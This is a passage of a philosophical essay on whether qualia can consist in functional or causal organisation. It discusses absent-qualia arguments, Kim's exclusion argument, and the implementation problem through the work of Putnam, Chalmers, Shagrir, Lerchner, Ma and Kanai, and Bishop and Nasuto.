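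The argument's two premises are that the nation could have the functional organisation of someone in pain and that it would still feel no pain. If both are true, that organisation is not enough for phenomenal character, and the nation is a case of absent qualia. The argument threatens realiser functionalism as much as role functionalism, because some enormous state of the population fills the pain role and should therefore be pain on the realiser view. Lewis accepted this principle, writing that the activity of a silicon chip, or of a huge assemblage of beer cans, might turn out to fill a mental role, though we know enough to rule this out in our own case.

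The first premise is weaker than it looks if the organisation that matters is a pattern of interactions among neurons. Four people could run the two-neuron circuit by Block's method, each responsible for one row of the table. The first would watch for 00 and post 11. But none of the four would correspond to neuron A, and no signal between them would correspond to A's inhibition of B. They would reproduce the circuit's changes of state without the interaction that causes them. The method also becomes absurd at the scale of a brain. Even if every neuron could only be on or off, 86 billion neurons would have 2<sup>86,000,000,000</sup> joint states, a number with about 26 billion digits, and the table would need at least one row for each state. Retellings in which each person plays one neuron preserve the interactions, but they need more than ten times the world's present population.

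That version leaves the intuition behind the second premise intact. Hardly anyone who pictures billions of people with radios believes that there is a headache in addition to the people's own headaches. But someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would see cells exchanging ions, and would find no more sign of a headache there. Block thought that the two cases differ, because people know independently that brains like theirs have experiences and don't know this about nations. This means there is better evidence for experience in brains, but brains and nations could both have experiences.

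Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that absent qualia are impossible, and he defended this view against Block in 1981. Part of the role of pain is to cause the belief that one is in pain. Suppose a state that doesn't hurt could fill the whole role. People in that state would be as convinced that they hurt as people in real pain. The hurt would then make no difference to what people believe about their own pains, so nobody could know by introspection that they hurt. But people do know this, so Shoemaker concluded that a state without the hurt could not fill the whole role.

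Block answered in 1980 that a hurt can have effects in human beings even if something else could have the same effects in another system. An electric motor could turn the wheels of a petrol car, but petrol still helps turn them in the cars that burn it. Similarly, the hurt of a toothache may cause the sufferer's belief that it hurts, while in the nation some painless state causes a belief just like it. Whether the sufferer then knows that it hurts depends on what knowledge requires. If it requires evidence that no counterfeit could match, Shoemaker's argument succeeds, but by that standard nobody knows that a tomato is in front of them either, since a good enough fake would look the same. At most, Shoemaker's argument shows that whatever fills the role has some phenomenal character, and he thought that the role didn't determine which one.

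### Things that can play the part of 3

*A Role for Qualia* (Rapaport, 2022) uses a distinction familiar in mathematics, between a role and its filler, to resolve an inconsistency among three claims: that the mental is functional, that qualia are mental, and that qualia are not functional. The number 3 has a place in a sequence that begins with 0 and in which every number has a successor. Many things can occupy that place. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learned arithmetic from sets. For Ernie, 3 is the set {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, where ∅ is the empty set. For Johnny, it is {{{∅}}}. Ernie's set has three members and Johnny's has one, but both children do the same arithmetic. Benacerraf concluded in 1965 that neither set is the number, and that any object can play the role of 3.

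Rapaport divides qualia in the same way, into qualia-roles, which are functional and mental, and qualia-fillers, which physically implement those roles and need not be functional or mental themselves. He illustrates the division with a recursive function, which has a starting value and a rule for getting from one value to the next. With the rule "add 2", starting at 0 gives 0, 2, 4 and so on, while starting at 1 gives 1, 3, 5 and so on. The rule corresponds to the functional theory of a mind and the starting value to the quale. Two people could share the rule but have different starting values, in which case they would experience the same traffic light differently.

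The comparison with numbers counts against the view that the abstract role constitutes redness. No truth about numbers depends on whether we choose Ernie's set or Johnny's. Rapaport thinks that something about experience does depend on the physical state that fills the role, and he says that he is content not to be able to single out the numbers but not content in the case of qualia. He places the look of red in that physical state, so the look becomes what he calls an implementation-level detail.

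His treatment of absent qualia is less convincing. He compares them to a recursive rule with no starting value, or to a variable with no value. But "add 2" produces no numbers without a starting value, whereas Block's nation, in which people with radios fill every role, answers questions for an hour. Block doubts whether these people are the right kind of thing to fill the roles, and a variable with no value does not capture that doubt.

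### Qualia in a virtual machine

Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, place qualia in virtual machines, at a level between the bare functional role and the physical material. A virtual machine is a system that exists because software, or something like it, is running on physical hardware. One example is a chess program evaluating a threat to its queen. An engineer examining the chips would find only voltages, but the program's state has causes and effects and can go wrong. Chrisley and Sloman propose that brains also run virtual machines, and that qualia are properties of the virtual machine states that lead people to think and talk about qualia.

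Their account gives these states a specific role. A visual system builds intermediate structures while perceiving a tomato, and some systems can attend to these structures as well as to the tomato. A person can notice that the tomato's edges blur when they squint, and work out that the change is in themselves, not the fruit. Art students may learn to notice more. Other intermediate states, such as those that control fast movements, may leave no record that the person could inspect. The account therefore predicts that people can introspect on some stages of processing but not others, which is a more specific claim than any of the three platitudes about pain.

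According to Chrisley and Sloman, the states people notice in themselves seem intrinsic, private and impossible to describe, but are not. They argue that people's being wrong about these properties does not rule out qualia. Ancient metalworkers had false beliefs about gold, but their word still referred to gold because gold caused them to use it. If "qualia" likewise refers to whatever causes and regulates people's use of the word, and virtual-machine states do that, then those states are qualia.

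The argument depends on whether the abstract pattern or the neural states cause what people say about their experience. When a person says "that red is indescribable", neurons in the motor cortex fire and muscles move the tongue. If neural activity fully explains the utterance, the word "qualia" might refer to the neural states rather than the pattern.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued in several works from the late 1980s onwards that higher-level properties face exactly this competition. Applied to role functionalism, his argument has five premises:

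1. The role property is not identical with the neural firing, F, that realises it.
2. Whenever a creature has the role property, it has some physical state that is sufficient for it.
3. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. (Kim called this causal closure.)
4. An event with one sufficient cause at a time has no other cause at that time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two assassins' bullets strike at once and either would have killed.
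5. Pain and F do not overdetermine behaviour in this way.

A cry is a physical event, so by the third premise it has a sufficient physical cause, and F is the obvious candidate. The role property is distinct from F by the first premise, so the fourth and fifth premises exclude it as a cause of the cry. The second premise rules out purely mental effects as well. Distress occurs whenever its own physical realiser does, so pain could cause distress only by causing that realiser, which is a physical event like the cry.

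The Ramsey sentence makes the result look almost inevitable. In it, x is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes crying out, and the role property is the property of having such an x. Saying that someone cried out because they had a state that tends to cause crying out is like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy. Realiser functionalists avoid this result by rejecting the first premise. If pain is F, it causes whatever F causes, but humans and Martians then share no single property of pain.

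The argument may prove too much. Firing is itself a higher-level matter than the movement of ions, and ions are made of smaller things, so perhaps only the most basic particles ever cause anything. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram weight can crush a box that none of its molecules could. He excluded only the property of having some other property that produces the effect. A concrete pattern of interaction, such as the wiring of neurons A and B in a particular brain, where one cell inhibits the other, is a feature of a physical whole and can have effects of its own. The abstract structure that A and B share with two relays is the property of having some two parts that obey the table, which is the kind of property Kim excluded.

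### Voltage and content

Lerchner applies Kim's principle of causal closure to computers, claiming that a voltage, rather than any pain, switches a logic gate. This claim is part of a wider contrast in *The Abstraction Fallacy* between vehicle causality, which belongs to the physical states that serve as symbols, and content causality, which would belong to what the symbols mean. In the paper's example, a circuit's voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. This physical change doesn't affect the computation, because both values count as the same symbol. Lerchner infers that the steps of the computation follow the mapmaker's rules and not the physics of the circuit.

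The argument conflates content with role. In the table for neurons A and B, 1 means only that a neuron is on, and the table would be just as true if nobody took it to mean anything more. Showing that meanings don't switch gates therefore leaves open whether roles do. Mitchell and Potter go further, according to The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, and hold that neural signals owe their causal power to what they mean to the organism, given its past experience. An animal's history may well explain why a neuron has its connections, but Lerchner could reply that the voltage still does the switching on any given occasion.

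His example of 2.0 and 2.1 volts also helps his opponents if we read it alongside Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply to Kim. Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red, who pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red did nothing. That is surely wrong, and Yablo's explanation was that red and scarlet don't compete to be the cause. Red is a determinable and scarlet is one of its determinates, a more specific way of being red. Red is also the better candidate for the cause, because Sophie would have pecked at crimson too, and "scarlet" includes detail that made no difference. Similarly, 2.1 volts was sufficient to switch a gate that switches at any voltage over 1.5, but it mattered only that the voltage was over the threshold. If pain stands to neural firing as red stands to scarlet, the fourth premise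 of Kim's argument fails, because pain and neural firing don't compete either.

Pain probably isn't related to firing as red is to scarlet. Scarlet and crimson differ in colour, the same respect in which both are red. F and inflated foot cavities don't seem to differ in how they are painful. They differ in chemistry and location, which the pain role doesn't specify. A functionalist can drop the analogy with colour and keep Yablo's point that a cause should contain no more detail than the effect requires, but would still need an argument that exclusion does not apply between a role property and its realiser.

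Interventionists offer such an argument by changing the account of causation. On James Woodward's account, roughly, X causes Y if changing X while holding other relevant causes fixed would change Y. An anaesthetic that stops pain also stops the groaning, but replacing F with another state that fills the same role would not. By this test, groaning depends on the pain rather than on which state realises it. Michael Baumgartner objected that nobody can change a person's pain while holding all their physical states fixed, so the test, taken strictly, would never count pain as a cause. Woodward replied that a state's own realisers should not be held fixed, because no experiment could separate the state from them.

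The interventionist idea also gives a way to tell a real higher-level variable from a gerrymandered one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) applies it to the question of when a physical system implements a computation, and calls for mappings that are faithful to what causes what and to what would have happened otherwise. In the two-neuron circuit, an experimenter can set the state to "same" by setting it to 00 or to 11. The next state is "same" either way, so the coarse variable has a definite effect. Grouping the states by whether A is on fails this test, because what A does next depends on B, which the grouping ignores. With A off, 00 leads to 11, where A is on, but 01 leads to 01, where A is still off.

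Kim's defenders can accept all of this and reply that it concerns prediction and control. Knowing that someone is in pain helps us stop the groaning, but on their view a cause has to produce its effect, and F produces the groaning. The dispute is then about what causation is, which is no closer to being settled in physics than in the philosophy of mind. Even if the interventionists are right, their argument shows only that the role property has effects, and the hurt could still consist in something other than the role.

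### If there is nothing more to explain

All these arguments assume that phenomenal character exists and that the causal role either captures it or misses it. Strong illusionists deny that it exists. Keith Frankish, whose position Chrisley and Sloman describe, holds that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion and that the task is to explain why it seems to exist. Someone looking at a tomato judges that their experience has an indescribable redness, and is disposed to say so, to remember it, and to be puzzled by it. Each of these has causes in the brain. If those causes would have produced the same judgements with or without any further redness, the judgements are not evidence of it. Nothing else seems to be evidence of it either. On this view, there is no phenomenal character for the causal role to leave out.

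On this view, Block's nation presents no special problem. It would insist that it was in pain, and its insistence would have the same kind of explanation as anyone else's. Rapaport reports that Daniel Dennett drew a comparison with money. A dollar seems to have a value of its own beyond what people will give for it, but economists don't need a theory of that extra value.

Lewis accepted that pain exists and is painful, but he rejected qualia when their defenders described them as what a special kind of information is about. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the yeast spread, does not know what it is like, and chemistry lessons will not teach them. Lewis argued that they lack the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want more. He compared people to a machine that stores facts and also makes templates from the patterns it meets. Given a complete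 description of a new pattern, the machine would have all the facts about it but still no template. A common objection is that someone can know what a very specific shade of red is like while seeing it, yet be unable to recognise or imagine it a minute later, so they seem to have the knowledge without the abilities.

Strong illusionism faces the objection that only a conscious subject can suffer an illusion. If it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are already having an experience, and pain that only seems to hurt is still bad. Illusionists reply that the seeming is a judgement or a disposition, not a further feeling. They also predict that people will find this hard to believe, which makes the theory hard to refute.

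If strong illusionists are right, no pattern constitutes phenomenal character, because phenomenal character does not exist. They must still explain, in terms of what brains do, why people feel certain of their experiences and call them private, intrinsic and impossible to describe. Chrisley and Sloman need much the same explanation. The two sides could agree on every mechanism and disagree only about whether "qualia" refers to the states those mechanisms monitor or to nothing.

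## When a physical system has an abstract organisation of its own

If redness consists in a pattern of interaction, there must be a fact about which physical systems have that pattern. A living brain has it and a closed book does not, but in other cases the answer can seem to depend on how we describe the system. Whether someone has a toothache does not depend on how anyone describes them, so if having a pattern does depend on description, a toothache cannot consist in a pattern.

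Philosophers call this the problem of implementation. On the standard definition, a physical system implements an abstract machine if some mapping f from the system's physical states to the machine's states preserves the transitions. Whenever the system is in physical state p and the machine's rule leads from f(p) to Q, the system must next enter a physical state q for which f(q) = Q. Several physical states can map to the same abstract state. In a computer chip, for instance, any voltage within a certain range counts as 1.

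The definition does not restrict the choice of f. Putnam, who had proposed in the 1960s that pain is a computational state, later used this freedom to argue against his own proposal.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving among them. The proof relies on the claim that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity that reach it keep changing.

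The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a rock warming in the morning sun shows how the proof works. When the two-neuron circuit starts with both neurons off, it runs through 00, 11, 00 and 11. Suppose the rock warms from 20 to 23 degrees over the same four steps.

| Step | Temperature of the rock | State under the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | 00 |
| 2 | 21 °C | 11 |
| 3 | 22 °C | 00 |
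| 4 | 23 °C | 11 |

The mapping groups 20 with 22 degrees and 21 with 23 degrees, so the rock goes from 00 to 11 and back just as the neurons do. It is odd to count 20 and 22 degrees as a single state, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it.

The same method works for longer runs and larger machines. A philosopher could list the states that someone's visual cortex passes through while they look at a tomato, then pair each one with the rock's state at a different moment. If implementing the right computation is enough for experience, the rock sees red under this mapping and has a toothache under another. Putnam took this as a reason to give up computational functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto use Bishop's version of the argument, "Dancing with Pixies",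 to conclude that computational functionalism would also make clouds, rivers and the economy conscious.

Searle made a similar claim in 1990, with much less detail, about the wall behind him. He argued that so many molecules are moving in the wall that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program. A big enough wall would match any program, including whichever one the brain is supposed to run. Searle concluded that physics alone does not make anything a computer, and that computation is observer-relative.

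### Separate parts and unused transitions

Matching one run of a machine is not enough to implement it, Chalmers replied. Part of the problem is reliability. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock might have stayed at 20 degrees, whereas the neurons go from 00 to 11 whatever the weather. The mapping also leaves out half of the circuit's table. The circuit would have stayed at 01 if it had started there, but no temperature of the rock maps to 01 at all. Chalmers required a system to satisfy every transition in the table, including those it never uses. (Some philosophers doubt that an unused transition can matter to what someone is feeling now.)

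Too many systems still meet this requirement, as Chalmers himself showed. Suppose an object contains a clock, which passes reliably through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we can map the clock's odd ticks to 00 and its even ticks to 11. When the dial is at 2, we can map every tick to 01, and when it is at 3, we can map every tick to 10. The object then satisfies all four rows of the table, whatever the conditions around it. The same method works for any automaton that receives no inputs. Chalmers thought most physical systems probably contain something that can serve as a clock and something, such as a mark on a rock, that can serve as a dial.

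Adding inputs and outputs doesn't help much. Chalmers compared two machines that output 0 for every number they receive. One does so directly, while the other first runs a long calculation to test whether the number is prime. If the simple machine also has a dial and records its inputs, it implements the complicated one under some mapping. If such a mapping were enough, a brain's internal organisation would hardly matter, because almost anything that behaved the same way would implement the same automaton.

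Chalmers's solution was to use a different kind of abstract machine. In an ordinary automaton, a state has no parts. In what he called a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list [S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, …, S<sub>n</sub>], and a rule for each item determines its next value from the present values of the others and the inputs. To implement such a machine, a physical system needs a separate physical part for each item, and for every combination of values, the parts must affect one another according to the rules.

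The clock and dial fail this test because neither neuron has a region of its own. To implement the two-neuron circuit, one region of the object would have to correspond to neuron A and another to neuron B, but whether each neuron counts as on depends on both the clock and the dial. Giving each neuron its own clock and dial does not help. With both dials at position 1, the two clocks alternate together like the neurons. But if someone moves B's clock forward by one tick, so that A is off and B is on, the clocks then go to 10 because neither affects the other, while the neurons would stay at 01. To correct this, a builder would have to make each part respond to the other, and the device would then have the circuit's pattern of interaction.

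The requirement becomes far stricter as the number of parts grows. A system of n on/off parts has 2<sup>n</sup> total states, and the transition from each of them must be right. Two neurons have four states, while 100 neurons have 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A rock that had matched a new state every microsecond since the Big Bang would have covered only about one in three million of them, so a rock is extremely unlikely to have such a complex pattern of interaction by accident. Building the system on purpose is much easier, because 100 components that each follow a simple local rule will get all 10<sup>30</sup> transitions right.

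### A device that is two gates at once

Chalmers's conditions exclude mappings that fit a system by luck, but more than one mapping can satisfy them. The philosopher Oron Shagrir described a device with two input voltages and one output voltage. The output is high (above 5 volts) if both inputs are high, low (below 2.5 volts) if both are low, and middle (in between) otherwise. To use the device as a logic gate, someone has to assign each band to 0 or 1.

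| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

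If only the high band counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If the middle band also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Each description is true for every combination of inputs, and each input has its own wire, so the device implements both gates by Chalmers's conditions.

Bishop and Nasuto describe a simpler gate whose output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts means "true". Switching between these readings only swaps two names, so inputs that are the same under one reading are also the same under the other. Shagrir's device is more troubling because inputs of 3 and 6 volts differ under the AND grouping but are the same under the OR grouping. The choice of grouping therefore changes the pattern and not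 just the names of its parts.

A machine made largely of such devices could implement two networks with the same hardware. If experience consists in the state of a network, one network might be in the state that constitutes seeing red and the other in the state that constitutes seeing green. A functionalist could accept that the machine has both experiences, perhaps in two subjects, but few people would want to say this about a brain.

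The device behaves as an AND gate under one grouping and as an OR gate under the other, whether or not anyone has thought of the groupings. Its computation is therefore not observer-relative, at least not in Searle's sense. If Searle's wall argument worked, there would be no facts about computation. With Shagrir's device the problem is that there are too many, and a functionalist needs a reason to connect experience with some of them rather than others.

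### Four attempts to deal with the surplus

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account starts from what a mechanism's parts do for the whole. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process physical states according to a rule that depends only on certain differences among the states, not on their material. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) use this account to separate the names of states from their groupings. Although calling a state "0" or "1" is arbitrary, grouping certain voltages together as one state is not arbitrary if the rest of the mechanism treats them alike.

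Suppose the output of Shagrir's device drives a motor that starts only above 5 volts. The motor stays off at both 1 volt and 4 volts, so the device is an AND gate in this machine. With a motor that starts at 2.5 volts, it would be an OR gate. The solution fails if an engineer connects one motor of each kind to the same output, because both groupings of voltages then make a difference to the machine.

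Function might break the tie, since the engineer may have installed one motor for a purpose and the other by mistake. For organisms, Marcin Miłkowski, another defender of mechanistic computation, appeals to natural selection instead of an engineer. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, and that one mechanism with one useful effect can still fit several incompatible computational descriptions. Also, if a circuit's function depends on its evolutionary history, two brains that are now physically identical could differ in what they compute, and so perhaps in whether they feel pain. Lewis's account of the madman has a similar problem, because it makes his pain depend on facts about other people.

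Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argued in 2022 that even a single motor cannot settle the matter. A motor has a vast number of microscopic states, and to say that it responds in the same way to 1 volt and 4 volts, someone must already have grouped those states into "running" and "stopped". The device and the motor together form a larger physical system, whose states can also be grouped in many ways. Hemmo and Shenker present this as a result of statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates microscopic states to large-scale ones, and conclude that every system implements many computations.

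They are probably right that basic physics does not single out one grouping, but the groupings differ physically. A running motor lifts a weight, heats the air and makes a noise, whereas an arbitrary half of its microscopic states has no reliable effect on anything. We can use this difference to dismiss most groupings, but not to choose between two that are equally reliable.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini tried to make such a standard precise in their robust mapping account of 2024. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of their book, sets out four criteria:

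- The physical states map to the states of the computation, and the system's lawful physical behaviour produces the computation's transitions.
- Every transition in the computation corresponds to one or more lawful physical changes.
- Each physical state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state to which it maps.
- An agent can use the system for computing.

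A description that meets only the mapping and transition criteria is weak. One that also preserves information is robust, and one that meets all four criteria is strong. A robust description is enough for a system to have what Anderson and Piccinini call the physical signature of computation, so a natural system can have it without a user.

The information criterion excludes the rock. We cannot tell how long the circuit has been running from the fact that it is in state 00, but we can tell from the rock's temperature of 22 degrees that it is in state 00 for the second time. The clock and dial fail for the same reason, because we can tell from each tick how many came before it. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini classify a construction of this kind as weak.

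For Shagrir's device, the result depends on whether the course of a computation includes its past. Under the AND grouping, low and middle both count as 0. If one input is 0, the output will be 0 whether that input is low or middle, so the two bands are equally informative about what happens next. But they differ in what they reveal about the past, because a low output shows that both inputs were 0, while a middle output leaves open that one of them was 1. The OR grouping has the same problem with middle and high. The criterion therefore doesn't favour either gate, since both groupings pass if only the future counts and both fail if the past counts as well.

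Anderson and Piccinini think that neural computation with a biological function can explain cognition, but that consciousness probably also requires physical qualities that a computational description leaves out. They argue that if experience were only structure and causal powers, there would be no phenomenal experience, but phenomenal experience exists. Kersten finds this argument hasty because illusionists deny only that consciousness is what some philosophers take it to be.

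In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed a more relaxed standard, by which a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The rule for the two neurons meets this standard because it predicts every state after the first, which makes it much shorter than a list of the states. The mapping for the rock is no shorter than a list because it has to give each temperature separately, and nobody can extend it without first working out what the circuit would do next.

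By this standard, AND and OR are both real patterns in Shagrir's device, since either description is much shorter than a full record of the voltages. Dennett accepted that, similarly, two people might find different patterns in someone's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right. This is plausible when the question is whether someone believes their train will be late, but less so when it is whether their tooth hurts.

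### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner's argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* goes further than Searle's, since he claims not only that computation depends on an observer but that the observer must already be conscious. It can be set out in six steps:

1. A computation is a series of transitions among symbols from a finite alphabet.
2. The physical states of brains and machines vary continuously. They do not come sorted into an alphabet, and the physics of a single process fits many alphabets equally well.
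3. So a physical process counts as a computation only if a mapmaker assigns its states to symbols.
4. A mapmaker can assign symbols only by connecting them with concepts.
5. Concepts consist of what an agent has extracted from its own experiences, in the way that the concept of red comes from many experiences of red.
6. So computation presupposes a being that already has experiences, and experience cannot be the result of computation.

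Functionalists assume that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. For Lerchner, the order is physics, consciousness, concepts and then computation.

Lerchner's example for the second step is a device that passes through a fixed series of stable voltages. Depending on the key used to read the voltages, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices, or noise. Nothing in the voltages makes one key correct, so he concludes that no particular computation belongs to the device.

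Lerchner's example is weaker than it seems. It mentions Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with the notes G, G, G and E flat. If the device is at the same voltage for all three Gs, no key that gives each voltage a single note can turn the series into E flat, G, G, G, because the first two notes differ and the first two voltages do not. A reader could get around this by treating tiny differences among the first three voltages as significant, as Putnam did with the rock, but the key would then probably fail the next time the device ran. The voltages do not determine what the series means, but they do determine which steps are alike, and functionalists are interested in that sort of pattern.

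The conclusion is also stronger than the earlier steps support. Suppose that every computation needs a conscious mapmaker. It would follow that computation did not make the first conscious beings conscious, since nobody was there to be their mapmaker. The same would not follow for a computer, because the conscious engineers who designed it were its mapmakers. To exclude the computer, Lerchner needs the separate point that an experience cannot depend on how an engineer reads a voltage, and whether the engineer is conscious is irrelevant to that point.

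### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai reply that Lerchner treats three choices as one: the label, the partition and the grain. A label is a name for a physical state, such as "1", "G" or "the price of copper". A partition sets the boundary of the system, the variables that describe it, and the changes an experimenter could make to it. The grain is the description's level of detail. Ma and Kanai argue that once someone has chosen a partition, the system's own behaviour can determine the best grain.

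They grant that labels are observer-relative and that no experience can consist in one. No experiment could show that a voltage is really a G and not a stock price. But partitions can be wrong, because a researcher who treats two brain regions as independent is predicting that stimulating one will not change the other, and an experiment could show that it does.

Ma and Kanai propose two criteria to exclude properties that depend only on labels from those that might constitute experience. First, a computational property must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without altering how they behave. Second, it must belong to a set of variables that constrain one another, and it must affect how the system responds when someone intervenes on those variables. In the two-neuron circuit, exchanging the names A and B turns 01 into 10, but two states still never change and two still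 alternate. Silencing B in state 01 leads to 00 and then 11, so the intervention changes what A does. The circuit therefore meets both criteria. A bimetallic strip that bends as it warms fails the second, because it has only one variable. Ma and Kanai regard the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

The distinction is most useful against Lerchner's inference from continuous physics to the need for a mapmaker. He accepts that circuits settle into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. He calls this discretisation and distinguishes it from alphabetisation, the further act of assigning those states to a predefined set of symbols. That is fair, but a functionalist may need only discretisation. When a gate responds in the same way to every voltage above its threshold, those voltages are already grouped by their effects, and the mapmaker only labels the group.

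Lerchner anticipates part of this reply. He argues that anyone who identifies a physical state as a "hidden state" or a "readout" has already applied an alphabet, and a follower could add that choosing which interventions to allow is also choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that a choice of interventions, unlike a label, can lead to false predictions about how a system will behave. This answer works when one partition predicts well and its rival badly, but not for Shagrir's device, where the AND and OR descriptions both yield only true predictions.

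For such cases Ma and Kanai turn to measures of grain. One is effective information, associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. An experimenter puts the inputs into each of their possible states equally often and calculates how much the output reveals about the setting. If Shagrir's device has three input bands, there are nine equally common settings. The output is low for one of them, high for one and middle for seven, so it carries about 0.99 bits of information. An AND gate has four equally common settings, of which one gives 1 and three give 0, so its output carries about 0.81 bits. The description with three bands therefore scores higher than the AND gate, and also higher than an OR gate, which scores the same as the AND gate.

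That answer is definite and doesn't depend on what anyone calls the voltages, but it does depend on which settings count as equally common. If the experimenter instead varied each input evenly between 0 and 10 volts, each input would be high half of the time, middle a quarter of the time and low a quarter of the time, rather than equally often in each band. The AND gate would still score 0.81, but the OR gate would drop to 0.34. Ma and Kanai acknowledge this. They say that the system determines its own grain only after someone has made an empirically disciplined choice of partition and interventions, and that the choice among measures of grain depends on what one takes consciousness to be. Their reply defeats the claim that all computational structure is a matter of labelling, but it leaves functionalists with some choices that physics does not yet settle.

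The tiers have less to do with the steps about concepts and experience. Lerchner holds that a cluster of similar data in a machine is not a concept of red unless it rests on an experience of red. Even if he is right about concepts, his conclusion does not follow, because a concept of a process is different from the process itself. Nobody could describe a star as fusing hydrogen without concepts, and perhaps nobody could have concepts without experience, but stars fused hydrogen long before anyone could describe them. Lerchner would answer that fusion is physical and computation is only a description. He set out to establish that claim by arguing from the need for an alphabet, so the steps about concepts can't be used to support it.

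Lerchner's account of living things raises a related difficulty. To avoid placing a little interpreter inside the head, he says that an organism's metabolism directly filters its continuous surroundings into discrete states, without the organism choosing how to divide them. But if a physical process in an organism can do this without an outside mapmaker, a functionalist can ask why one in a circuit cannot. Lerchner needs a difference between metabolism and circuitry that matters for experience, and the need for an alphabet does not provide one.

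### Bishop and Nasuto's rejoinder

Bishop and Nasuto accept that voltages constrain one another whether or not anyone observes them. They reply to intrinsic computational functionalism, which they attribute to Kanai, that "the right organisation" refers to an abstract type that many physical systems could share, not to a particular set of voltages. Someone still has to decide which systems belong to that type. In their view, the functionalist has moved the abstraction from the labels to the causal structure without removing it.

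Bishop and Nasuto are right that an organisation is a type, but it does not follow that belonging to the type depends on a mapmaker. Things with a mass of one kilogram also form a type, and although people chose the unit, they do not decide how heavy a stone is. The objection would also apply to Bishop and Nasuto's own theory that consciousness depends on metabolic self-maintenance, in which a living system continually produces and repairs its own parts. This too is a type that many organisms share.

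They try to avoid this consequence by claiming only that each token, or instance, of consciousness is identical with some particular physical process. They make no claim about what consciousness is as a type. But they also say that to find out whether a new system is conscious, investigators must determine whether it is "the relevant process". Nobody can apply that test to an unfamiliar creature without knowing what makes a process relevant, and any account of that will describe a type.

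Bishop and Nasuto also object that only a system with a metabolism has anything at stake. A hungry animal will die if it does not eat, so its hunger matters to it in a way that no variable matters to a thermostat. This objection does not depend on abstraction, because two systems with the same causal organisation could have different physical constitutions. Ma and Kanai accept that biochemistry may turn out to be essential, and their criteria do not exclude Bishop and Nasuto's view.

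A functionalist can still ask what about metabolism gives an organism something at stake. Bishop and Nasuto's answer relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described living systems as closed in the sense that the activity of the whole produces and maintains each component. They add that Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved mathematically that this closure is all or nothing, and that adding components to an ordinary mechanism will never produce it gradually. But closure can be defined mathematically without mentioning carbon or water, so it is itself an abstract organisation. If closure is what matters, Bishop and Nasuto agree with functionalists that a pattern can constitute experience and disagree about which one does. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to say that the chemistry matters in addition to the closure, yet they allow that a non-biological system could be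 conscious.

### Causal organisation without computation

Much of the dispute concerns the word "computation", and a functionalist could stop using it. They could claim instead that redness consists in a certain causal organisation, whether or not anyone calls it a computation. Ma and Kanai come close to this when they say that their position may count as a different one for readers who reserve "computation" for symbols that someone interprets.

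Lerchner's first step would then not apply. A causal organisation need not have an alphabet, or even discrete states. For example, the voltages of two neurons could vary smoothly, with each falling faster the higher the other is. Lerchner extends his argument to analogue devices with the example of a clock, which he says tells the time only because people read the angles of its hands as hours. That is true of telling the time, but the gears would still turn the minute hand twelve times for each turn of the hour hand if nobody had ever divided the day into hours.

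Changing the word does not solve the problem of multiple groupings. Hemmo and Shenker say that the problem affects causal functionalism as much as the computational kind, and the two-neuron circuit gives a simple example. We can describe the circuit by the states of A and B, or by the state of A and whether A and B agree. Both descriptions contain the same information. In the first, each neuron affects the other. In the second, agreement affects A, but A does not affect agreement. A alternates if the neurons agree and stays the same if they don't, while whether they agree never changes. If a theory requires variables to constrain one another, the circuit would therefore meet that requirement under the first description but not the second.

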